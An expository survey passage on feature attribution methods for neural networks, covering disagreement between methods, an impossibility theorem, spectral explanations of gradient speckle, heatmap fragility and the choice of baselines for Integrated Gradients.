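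On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk category, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Disagreement was greater for the loan data and greater still for text, where most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same position. Part of this increase may occur simply because longer rankings have more ways to differ.

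On photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so there was almost no relationship between their pixel rankings. Rank correlation gives the order of thousands of unimportant pixels as much weight as the order of the important ones, so this result doesn't establish that the brightest areas of the two importance maps differed. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on the same photographs, but they scored a few large regions instead of single pixels.

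In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the defendants' network and, where the two disagreed, chose one. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0 percent. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 percent), a match with their own intuition (32 percent), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent). These reasons have little to do with what the user wants to know. Choosing by intuition is especially risky for someone checking whether a model relies on something unexpected.

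Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm or ease of implementation, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, combines the first two groups, a total of 12 people.

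### The impossibility theorem

The pluralist view implies that a score designed to answer one question can answer another poorly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a strong version of this for methods that are "complete and linear". Complete means the same as in the last section, except that the baseline may also be a distribution of inputs, in which case the model's average output over that distribution replaces its output at a single baseline. Linear here means only that if a model is a sum of terms that each use a single feature, each feature's score must equal the score the method would give it for its term alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley methods that includes KernelSHAP, meet both conditions.

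The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. In recourse, for example, someone who wants to change a decision needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature. In the search for spurious features, an auditor wants to know whether the output responds at all to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

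A single feature is enough to see the difficulty. Take the input x1 = 2, a baseline of 0, and four possible models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score for x1 | Effect of raising x1 slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| x1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 2·x1 − 3·ReLU(x1 − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from the baseline. So x1 scores 1 in each of the first three models, although each responds differently to a small increase in x1. The first and last models behave identically near 2, but x1 has a different score in each. Adding 0.3·x2 to every model leaves the scores for x1 unchanged because of linearity.

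Suppose that a user sees a score of 1 and must decide whether increasing x1 raises or lowers the output. Any rule based on the score alone must treat the second and third models alike. If the rule gives the answer "raises" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the second model and 1 − p for the third. These two success rates always add up to 1, so the rule does no better than a coin toss when averaged over the two models.

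Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every input, every feature and every pair of local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, under two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the region the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The set of possible models must also include ones that combine the local behaviour with a few linear pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. They prove this by changing the model outside the region to give the score any chosen value. As a result, the sensitivity and specificity of a test based on the score add up to at most 1, where each is the success rate on the least favourable model.

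This guarantee covers the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to read. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The first is an average-case result for simple polynomials. For example, suppose the model is a·x² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The score is then 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate between 25 and 50 percent, but their stated condition on the baseline doesn't ensure this. A fixed baseline of 0.8 meets the condition, yet the signs then differ only about 2 percent of the time.

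The second reason is an experiment that trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For 20 test inputs, the experiment varied a feature by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is less damaging than it looks, because it concerns single pixels, while people usually interpret whole regions of a heatmap. The experiment also used only 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, which may be too few for some networks.

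Each score in the table above correctly gives the change in output between 0 and 2, so the theorem doesn't show that complete scores are false. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Where the gradient exists, it can always distinguish a negligible effect from a larger one if the region is small enough, while complete and linear methods can still fail there. In a wider region, the gradient can fail too.

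*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common explanations reveal nothing about an arbitrary function beyond its prediction, but become informative if the user can assume the function is simple or robust. Simplicity alone may not be enough, since *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. That paper proposes scoring groups of features together.

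The most practical way around the theorem is to define the task and then run the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more, and knows that the slope never exceeds 1. If the output does change that much, it must differ from its starting value over a range of feature values at least 0.01 wide. Testing increases of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 will therefore reveal a difference.

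The number of trials needed rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that answering the same question about ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 random trials for a detection rate above 90 percent with no false alarms. Answering it also requires a limit on the slope, which users of a deep network seldom know. Direct queries work best for a few suspected features, so a quickly computed heatmap can still help users choose which features to test.

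### Every score as a linear fit

The two camps that Krishna and colleagues found have a mathematical explanation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the model by a linear one near the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the altered copies of the input on which they fit the linear model, and in their loss, meaning the error they minimise. Seven of the eight are:

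| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added, with σ shrinking to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | all features multiplied by one random factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the same, with the factor close to 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | one feature singled out at a time | outputs |
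| LIME | random sets of features set to zero, with exponential weights | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |

The eighth, C-LIME, uses the same noise as SmoothGrad but matches outputs. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and DeepLIFT don't fit this account.

The averages appear because the constant with the smallest mean squared distance from a set of numbers is their average. SmoothGrad's score of 0.159 for x1 is therefore the constant that best matches the slopes of the noisy copies. Integrated Gradients instead matches slopes with respect to the random factor. Since x1 rises by 2 as the factor goes from 0 to 1, its average slope of 0.5 becomes a score of 1.

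Han and colleagues call their main result a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear model fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the best linear model's error over all inputs. The plain gradient at (2, 1) corresponds to the linear model 1 + 0.3·x2, which is exact whenever x1 is at least 1. At (0, 1), it predicts 1.3, but the true output is 0.3. The theorem rules out a method that is best everywhere, but the neighbourhood where a given method fails may not matter to anyone.

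Han and colleagues recommend choosing between methods with a test they call model recovery. To pass, a method must exactly recover the model being explained if that model is linear. For the model 3·x1 + x2 at the input (1, 10), the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, (3, 1), while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input return the weights multiplied by the input, (3, 10). Han and colleagues therefore recommend added noise, or Integrated Gradients without its final multiplication, for continuous data. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For other discrete data, they found no suitable method among the eight and suggest designing one.

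This advice favours what Ancona and colleagues call local attribution. Someone who wants a global attribution, meaning each feature's contribution to the total, needs (3, 10). Model recovery is a good test for a method meant to describe how the model responds to changes, but it can't show whether the user should be asking about those responses.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects how methods perform in tests. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They then altered the features each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A faithfulness test can therefore favour methods that change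 the input in the same way the test does.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey extend the pluralist view to a wider range of methods, which they describe by five specification choices:

- **Value function:** what the model is taken to predict when some features are absent.
- **Reference:** the input, or distribution of inputs, used for comparison.
- **Path:** the route from the reference to the input.
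- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered inputs count as nearby.
- **Conservation rule:** what quantity the method passes back through the network and divides among the features.

A method may use only some of these. SmoothGrad needs a perturbation distribution, Integrated Gradients needs a reference and a path, and DeepLIFT needs a reference and a conservation rule. The list leaves out several choices that can also reverse a ranking, such as the output to differentiate and the treatment of signs, but their ten-item reporting checklist includes these:

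| Part of the report | Items |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. model and output; 2. what counts as a feature, and any change made for display; 3. baseline |
| The method | 4. value function or perturbation distribution; 5. path or sampling plan; 6. axioms satisfied and not satisfied; 7. approximation error, number of samples and random seeds |
| The evidence | 8. whether scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised; 9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; 10. known weaknesses that apply |

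Their sample report for an image classifier takes only a few lines. It specifies the logit of the predicted class, individual pixels, a blurred baseline, a straight path with 200 steps, and an integration error below 1 percent relative to a 2,000-step run. With this detail, another researcher could tell that two heatmaps differ because one used a blurred baseline and the other a black one.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a procedure for investigating a disagreement. Researchers first check that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature. They then compare the value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with more steps or samples. They should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more loosely. The two explanations must concern the same model behaviour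 and the same kind of influence, but a difference still counts if it comes from how they treat absent features or interactions.

Users can learn something about the model from a disagreement between methods with different specifications, provided they know what each method measures. The procedure's principle that such a disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model" therefore goes too far. At (2, 1), for example, the slope for x1 is 0, while its average slope on the line from the zero baseline is 0.5. The two would be equal in a linear model, so the difference shows that the model's response to x1 changes somewhere between the baseline and the input.

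### Which map to act on

A reader can know every setting behind two conflicting heatmaps and still not know which one to act on. A longer methods section wouldn't much help the practitioners who had no way to resolve such conflicts. Pluralism could even make their position worse by giving them respectable reasons to keep both maps.

Pluralists reply that the decision at hand determines the question, which narrows the choice of settings. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist studying protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list of features without false positives, because acting on a listed feature should change the loan decision. The scientist may tolerate false positives more readily than a missed discovery, because expertise can weed out false positives.

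Suppose a credit score is f = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2, where x1 is savings and x2 is income, and an applicant is at (2, 1). More savings won't raise the score, and the gradient, (0, 0.3), correctly shows that more income would. An auditor who asks what produced the current score needs to compare the applicant with someone else instead. Relative to somebody at (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.3), so savings matter most. Relative to somebody at (1.5, 0), it gives (0, 0.3), because both people have savings above 1, where the score no longer depends on savings.

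This works when the person asking the question also chooses the settings. A lender that wanted to hide its reliance on savings could choose the second comparison, disclose every setting and publish a technically correct explanation in which savings score zero. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that an interested party can pick, from many plausible explanations, the one that suits its incentives, and that judges and regulators would struggle to tell whether it is acceptable. Disclosure alone doesn't solve this problem, so the auditor would have to fix the comparison before anyone computed the scores, or be able to run the model independently.

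Another response is to train models so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods part of the training objective, so developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may make a model easier to explain, but it doesn't help anyone who must explain an existing model. Two methods can also agree on a misleading answer.

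The reply is weakest when the question doesn't determine the setting. Someone who asks how the model behaves "near" an input has a reason to use SmoothGrad but may have no reason to prefer a particular noise level. The SAM study found that modest changes in noise can alter an ordinary network's map. In the credit example, x2 ranks first at σ = 1, but x1 ranks first at σ = 2. A user who can't justify either value shouldn't act on the ranking, but can still set each feature to zero in turn and see how far the output falls.

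## Does the noise in a gradient map come from the model?

The plain gradient of an image classifier usually gives a speckled heatmap, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smoothing the map hides part of how the network decides if the network relies on those pixels, but it makes the map clearer and loses little information if the speckle comes from fluctuations in the gradient that hardly affect the decision.

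Backpropagation computes derivatives exactly, so the speckle is a real property of the network's function. But some properties of a network come from its architecture and exist before training. The dispute is therefore over whether the speckle reflects fine detail that the network has learned to use or is a side effect of its architecture.

### Fast variation has steep slopes

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour) explains the speckle in terms of frequency. If one pixel goes gradually from black to white while the others stay fixed, the model's output traces a curve. Fourier analysis describes this curve as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. The frequency ω of a wave is the number of complete rises and falls it makes between black and white. It describes how the output responds to the brightness of one pixel, not a pattern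 across the image.

A wave of height A and frequency ω has a steepest slope of 2πωA, so differentiation multiplies each wave by an amount proportional to its frequency. A fast ripple can therefore have a steeper slope than a slow wave that changes the output much more. Averaging over noise shrinks fast ripples more than slow waves, because the upward and downward slopes cancel when the noise shifts the pixel by more than the length of a ripple. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, averaging multiplies each wave by e^(−2π²σ²ω²), which falls quickly as the frequency rises.

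Suppose the output is the sum of a slow wave with a height of 1 and a frequency of 1, and a ripple with a height of 0.1 and a frequency of 20. If the pixel range has a length of 1, their steepest slopes are:

| Noise level | Slow wave | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| σ = 0.01 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| σ = 0.05 | 6.0 | almost 0 |

Without noise, the ripple has the steeper slope even though it moves the output only a tenth as far. Its slope also reverses within a small change in brightness. Two pixels of nearly the same shade can therefore get quite different scores, which can make a heatmap look noisy.

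Differentiation is a high-pass filter, because it favours high frequencies, and averaging is a low-pass filter. SmoothGrad combines the two, so it mostly shows a band of frequencies in between. The noise level σ sets the centre of that band at 1/(2πσ), which is about 16 at σ = 0.01 and 3 at σ = 0.05.

### Squared gradients and contradictory rankings

For SmoothGrad-Squared, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour derive a filter of ω²·e^(−8π²σ²ω²). The first factor comes from differentiation and the second from the noise. If three pixels affect the output through waves of equal height but different frequency, the filter gives them these relative scores:

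| Noise level | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 4 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.02 | 0.97 | 3.5 | 9.7 | ω = 4 |
| σ = 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.68 | ω = 2 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.00005 | ω = 1 |

Their proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory rankings works in the same way. It uses two pixels that contribute equally overall but at different frequencies. The faster-varying pixel ranks first with little noise and second with more, although neither should rank above the other. For frequencies of 1 and 2, the order changes at a noise level σ of about 0.077.

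The filter is not exact, however. Squared slopes can't cancel, so strong noise doesn't remove a steady ripple from their average. For two steady waves of equal height with frequencies of 1 and 2, the faster wave's average squared slope stays about four times as large as the slower wave's, no matter how strong the noise becomes. With 4 instead of 8 in its exponent, the formula would fit the other calculation called SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the signed slopes and then squares the result.

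The conclusion still holds despite this problem. In the two-feature example, min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1), the average squared slope for x2 is 0.09 at every σ. For x1 it is 0.023 at σ = 0.5 and 0.159 at σ = 1, so averaging the squares also reverses the ranking as σ changes.

### Matching the noise to the model

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour use the entropy rule described earlier to set an upper limit on the noise level σ. Within that limit, they choose the σ whose filter best matches the model's mix of frequencies. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two mixes have the same proportions and 0 when they share no frequencies. To find this σ, they multiply the total SmoothGrad-Squared score by σ^2.5 and choose the σ that gives the largest product. Users can do this for a whole dataset, a single image or a single pixel.

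Two people who follow this rule should get the same σ, which removes one source of disagreement. But the rule picks the band that extracts the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. It also relies on the inexact filter and on an assumption that holds only if the noisy copies stay close to the original image, while the entropy rule allows much stronger noise than that.

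In tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, the results were mixed. For a vision transformer, the chosen σ beat the usual setting on both tests. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it did worse on the removal test, where the class probability averaged 0.187 as the top pixels disappeared, compared with 0.157 for the usual setting. (A lower value is better.)

They also suggest averaging the squared maps over the whole range of noise levels, so that no single band determines the ranking. A second map shows the noise level at which each pixel scores highest. These noise levels can be compared only within one image, because a frequency that is high in one photograph may be low in another.

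### Smoother units give smoother maps

The frequency analysis describes what happens to fast variation, but not where it comes from. Two of the same researchers took up this question in a later study, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025). The team suspected that the variation comes from the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1.

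They measure speckle by expected frequency, which is the average frequency of the waves that make up a heatmap, weighted by their power. This time, the waves run across the heatmap, so speckle consists of high-frequency waves and large patches consist of low-frequency ones. If three quarters of a map's power is in waves that repeat 4 times across the image and one quarter is in waves that repeat 60 times, the expected frequency is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 60 = 18. A lower value means a smoother map.

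Their theorem connects the two kinds of frequency. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a function that changes sharply with brightness tends to have a gradient that changes sharply across the image. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because the proof treats the trained network as a much simpler model and reduces the training data to a single example.

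For these experiments, they replaced each ReLU with a rounded version called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)).

The setting β controls how sharp the bend is, and a very large β gives a ReLU. At β = 0.9, the slope rises gradually from 0.29 at z = −1 to 0.71 at z = 1. The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and two sizes of Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Within each dataset, the networks had the same architecture and stopped training at the same accuracy. Over ten training runs for each dataset, the expected frequency rose with β on average in all four cases.

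They also measured what they call the explanation gap. A method such as SmoothGrad explains a smoother function than the network itself, and the gap is the squared difference between the gradients of the two functions, added up over the data. Because most methods don't make their smoother function explicit, the study estimates the gap by the change in expected frequency. On Imagenette, the values were as follows, in units that matter only for comparison:

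| Network | Method | Expected frequency | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU | SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| SoftPlus, β = 0.9 | plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| SoftPlus, β = 0.9 | SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The SoftPlus network's plain gradient was smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, so there was little noise left for SmoothGrad to remove from the SoftPlus gradient. The plain gradient is also the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions, so its gap is zero by definition.

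The estimated gap is a crude measure of faithfulness. Moving a heatmap sideways doesn't change its expected frequency, so the estimate can be zero for a map that highlights the wrong pixels. Integrated Gradients has an estimated gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although it can rank features in the opposite order from the plain gradient. SmoothGrad doesn't need the estimate, because its map is the gradient of a blurred model and can be subtracted directly from the plain gradient.

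The evidence on the cause of the speckle is stronger, because the experiments changed only the activation function. They show that sharp bends in that function make the maps of these small networks more speckled. But training stopped at validation accuracies of 60 to 80 percent. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the Imagenette networks for about 200 epochs, the trend was less clear and the smoother networks were less accurate. They attribute the lower accuracy to the loss of high-frequency information. If that is right, some of the fast variation helps the network classify images. They also note that ReLU networks have better-established starting weights and usually train more easily, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

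Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also made the maps considerably more speckled. A vision transformer gave the opposite of the expected result, with a value of 0.239 for ReLU and 0.248 for GELU, a smoother unit. Adding noise to the training images had a negligible effect, although Smilkov and colleagues had found it made heatmaps clearer.

### Why a tiny change can alter a map

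Sharp bends also make it possible to alter a heatmap without altering the prediction. The function max(x1, x2) outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so all the importance moves from one feature to the other.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. The gradient's direction barely changes where the surface is nearly flat, but where the surface curves sharply, a short move along it can change that direction a lot without changing the output. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is infinite.

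Smoothing a function's corners limits how quickly its gradient can change. The maximum above equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If SoftPlus with β = 10 replaces the ReLU, the gradient changes only from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525) between the same two points. The order of the two scores still changes, but they are too close for the order to mean much.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* shows that, for a model with a single unit H(w·x), moving the input a distance d changes the gradient by at most C·‖w‖²·d, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and C is the greatest curvature of H. For SoftPlus, C is β/4, so halving β halves the limit. For a ReLU, C is infinite, so there is no limit. A deep network has many units, but sharp bends in the activation function and large weights may also make its map unstable.

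An image can also move in many directions. Changing all 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph by one brightness level out of 255 is barely visible, yet it moves the image about 1.5 times as far as taking one channel of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. A move too small to see can therefore cross many bends.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) started with 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and found altered versions that looked the same to a person and kept the same predicted label but had very different heatmaps. In some examples, the highlighted areas moved to parts of the image that a person wouldn't consider relevant. The heatmaps changed not only with the plain gradient but also with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compare the input with a baseline, so using a baseline doesn't prevent the problem.

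The researchers searched for these changes deliberately, so their results show that the changes exist but not how often they arise by accident. The results also don't show that either map is wrong, because the plain gradient gives the correct slopes at both images. But they do undermine a common use of heatmaps, because a doctor reading one scan's map usually assumes that it would also apply to an almost identical scan, and in a network with sharp bends it may not.

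### Changing the network or only the backward pass

If sharp bends cause both the speckle and the instability, an obvious remedy is to train a smoother network. Adversarial training does this indirectly, and the SAM study found that it makes the outlines of objects visible in plain gradient maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines it with the Gaussian filter described earlier, which blurs the feature maps after an early layer. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but adding the filter lowers it further only on Imagenette:

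| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

In return, adversarial training raises accuracy on adversarial examples from 4.8 to about 54 percent on CIFAR-10, so someone who needs a robust network anyway also gets cleaner maps. Using it only to get a clearer explanation means accepting about 10 to 30 more mistakes in every 100 images.

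The maps became more concentrated on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels score equally and close to 1 when a few have nearly all the importance, rose from 0.49 to 0.68 with adversarial training and was 0.67 with the filter. But the ordinary network's gradient maps were the most stable on all three datasets, measured by how much a map changes relative to the logits. Adversarial training made the maps less stable, and the filter reversed only part of that loss.

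The 65 participants in the study saw images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in the classification at 2.02 with the ordinary network's maps and 3.14 with the filtered network's. The clearer maps led people to trust the filtered network more, even though it is about 10 percentage points less accurate on these two datasets.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, soften only the backward pass, leaving the network and its predictions unchanged. At each ReLU, they multiply the derivative by the probability that the unit would be on if its input z varied randomly, instead of by 1 or 0. With a standard deviation of 1, this probability is 0.54 for z = 0.1 and 0.46 for z = −0.1, so a tiny change in z no longer switches a path on or off. They soften max pooling in a similar way.

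They tested the idea on ResNet-50, VGG and a vision transformer, using five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. Replacing the gradient with the softened version improved the average result in 46 of 60 comparisons. This avoids the loss of accuracy from retraining, but the scores are no longer the gradient of the network, and they can differ between networks that compute the same function. In the two-feature example at (2, 1), a network can compute min(x1, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) or as 1 − ReLU(2 − 2·x1)/2. With a standard deviation of 1 in both, the softened score for x1 is 0.159 in the first network and 0.023 in the second. The first score matches SmoothGrad at σ = 1, which suggests that the method is meant to approximate SmoothGrad, but the second shows that it can fail to do so.

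### Whether the network needs the fine detail

The best evidence that architecture causes some of the speckle comes from Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They traced the fine detail in ResNet-50's gradient maps back through the layers and found that it increased sharply at each max-pooling layer. On the backward pass, max pooling sends the whole derivative to the position that had the largest value and nothing to the others. In a two-by-two window, three of the four positions get zero, which produces a checkerboard-like pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar increase, so the network can't have learned it from data. Replacing max pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the increase.

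They then removed the fine detail from the gradient and checked how well the rest predicted the output after a small change to the image. The prediction was almost as accurate as with the full gradient, and much better than with a gradient of zero, a shuffled gradient or random noise. Their conclusion that the fine detail is uninformative goes too far, because fine detail in a gradient affects the predicted output only if the change to the image also contains fine detail. A gradient without it could perfectly predict the effect of brightening a whole region but fail to predict the effect of changing isolated pixels.

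Filtering the gradient also made the maps better at identifying the pixels that affect the class probability. On a measure that combines adding and removing pixels, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.18 to 0.28 and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37. Muzellec and colleagues chose the amount of filtering to maximise this score on other images, so an improvement was likely. But stability, which they did not optimise, also improved for both methods. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did not improve, and a separate measure of fidelity barely changed for most methods.

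Fine detail seems to be useful in some networks. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, compute attributions from altered copies of an image and can emphasise either its coarse shapes or its edges and textures. Across five ImageNet networks, scores on the test that adds pixels in order of importance differed by 19 to 36 percent between the best and worst balance of coarse and fine detail. The best balance favoured fine detail in two of the five. This evidence about speckle is indirect, because the method alters the image instead of filtering its gradient, but it counts against removing fine detail from every network's map by default.

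The two sides have therefore shown different things. Mehrpanah and colleagues have shown that speckle can come from sharp bends in the function, so a smoothed map of a ReLU network describes a smoother function than the one that makes the predictions. Muzellec and colleagues have shown that part of the speckle is present before training, and that removing it can make a map better at finding the pixels that matter.

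Neither result shows whether a particular bright speck marks a pixel the network needed for its decision. Someone investigating how easily a small change could alter the output should keep the speckle, because the slopes are real. There is good reason to smooth it when looking for the parts of an image behind a prediction, but the researcher should then test the highlighted region by altering it and rerunning the original network.

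## What should stand for an absent feature?

Most models need a value for every feature, so a researcher can't test part of an image by leaving it out and must choose something to put in its place. Users of Integrated Gradients make the same choice when they pick a baseline. The scores depend on which value they use to represent an absent feature.

In the two-feature example, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at the input (2, 1), four choices give these scores:

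| Baseline | Scores for x1 and x2 | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0.3) | why the output is 1.3 instead of 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.3) | why it is higher than for an input where x1 is already at its useful limit |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | why it is higher than for an input with the same x2 but no x1 |
| spread evenly from 0 to 2 for x1 and from 0 to 1 for x2 | (0.25, 0.15) | why it is 1.3 instead of 0.9, the average over that range |

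All four rows are exact, and x2 ranks first only in the second row. The last row averages the scores over many baselines, which differs from computing scores once from the average baseline. The average baseline is (1, 0.5), which gives scores of (0, 0.15) and puts x2 first. x1 affects the output only below 1. Half of the baselines have x1 below 1, but the average baseline has x1 at exactly 1, so x1 scores 0.

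Mamalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, call attribution ill-defined without a specified baseline. They point out that the task itself requires one, however simple the model. Even in a linear model, a weight multiplied by a feature's value is the right score only if the baseline is zero.

### Six kinds of missing image

Zero is often a meaningful feature value. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, a patient whose blood sugar is zero, a fatal level, gets a score of zero for that feature because the reading equals its baseline. A patient with normal blood sugar gets a large negative score because normal blood sugar carries far less risk than a fatal level, although no doctor would think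 a normal reading worth mentioning.

A black baseline treats black pixels as missing, as gradient times input does when black is encoded as 0. In the heatmap for a photograph of a killer whale, the black parts of the whale therefore don't stand out. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare the black image with five alternatives:

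| Baseline | Idea of absence | Characteristic fault |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | no light | black pixels score zero even when they form the object |
| Farthest image | every pixel at the end of the range farther from its real value | contains a lot of information about the original |
| Blurred copy | no fine detail | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | a pixel could have any value | some pixels match the baseline by chance and score almost zero |
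| Gaussian noise around the image | a pixel could have any value near its real one | the same chance matches, and weak noise leaves the image recognisable |
| Training images | any image from the training data | needs more samples, and passes through mixtures of two photographs |

The farthest image solves the colour problem, because no pixel can equal its own baseline. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.3 has a baseline of 1 and a pixel at 0.8 has a baseline of 0. But it looks like a harsh photographic negative in which a person could often still recognise the object, so it hardly represents a lack of information. Blurring is closer to the everyday idea of missing information, but a patch of plain blue sky barely changes when blurred, so it gets little credit even if the model relies on its colour.

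### Expected Gradients

Chance matches with a random baseline largely disappear if the user draws many baselines and averages the scores. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced a fast way to do this, called Expected Gradients. They needed it to be fast because they used it during training, to reward models whose attributions were smooth or sparse. For a distribution D of baselines, the score for feature i is

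EG_i = average of (x_i − b_i) · ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)),

with b drawn from D and α drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

For each sample, Expected Gradients uses a new baseline and a single random point on the line from it to the input, which avoids computing a full path for every baseline. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines, but only with enough samples. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, Expected Gradients was further from the correct total than Integrated Gradients.

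They also connect Expected Gradients to SmoothGrad. If the baselines are noisy copies of the input, b = x + ε, the formula becomes the average of −ε_i · ∂F/∂x_i (x + uε), where u is 1 − α. (Their version omits the minus sign.) This resembles the variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input, since both average gradients at randomly shifted copies of the image. But the SmoothGrad variant multiplies by x + ε instead of −ε, and it always shifts the image by the full ε, while Expected Gradients shifts it by a random fraction of ε.

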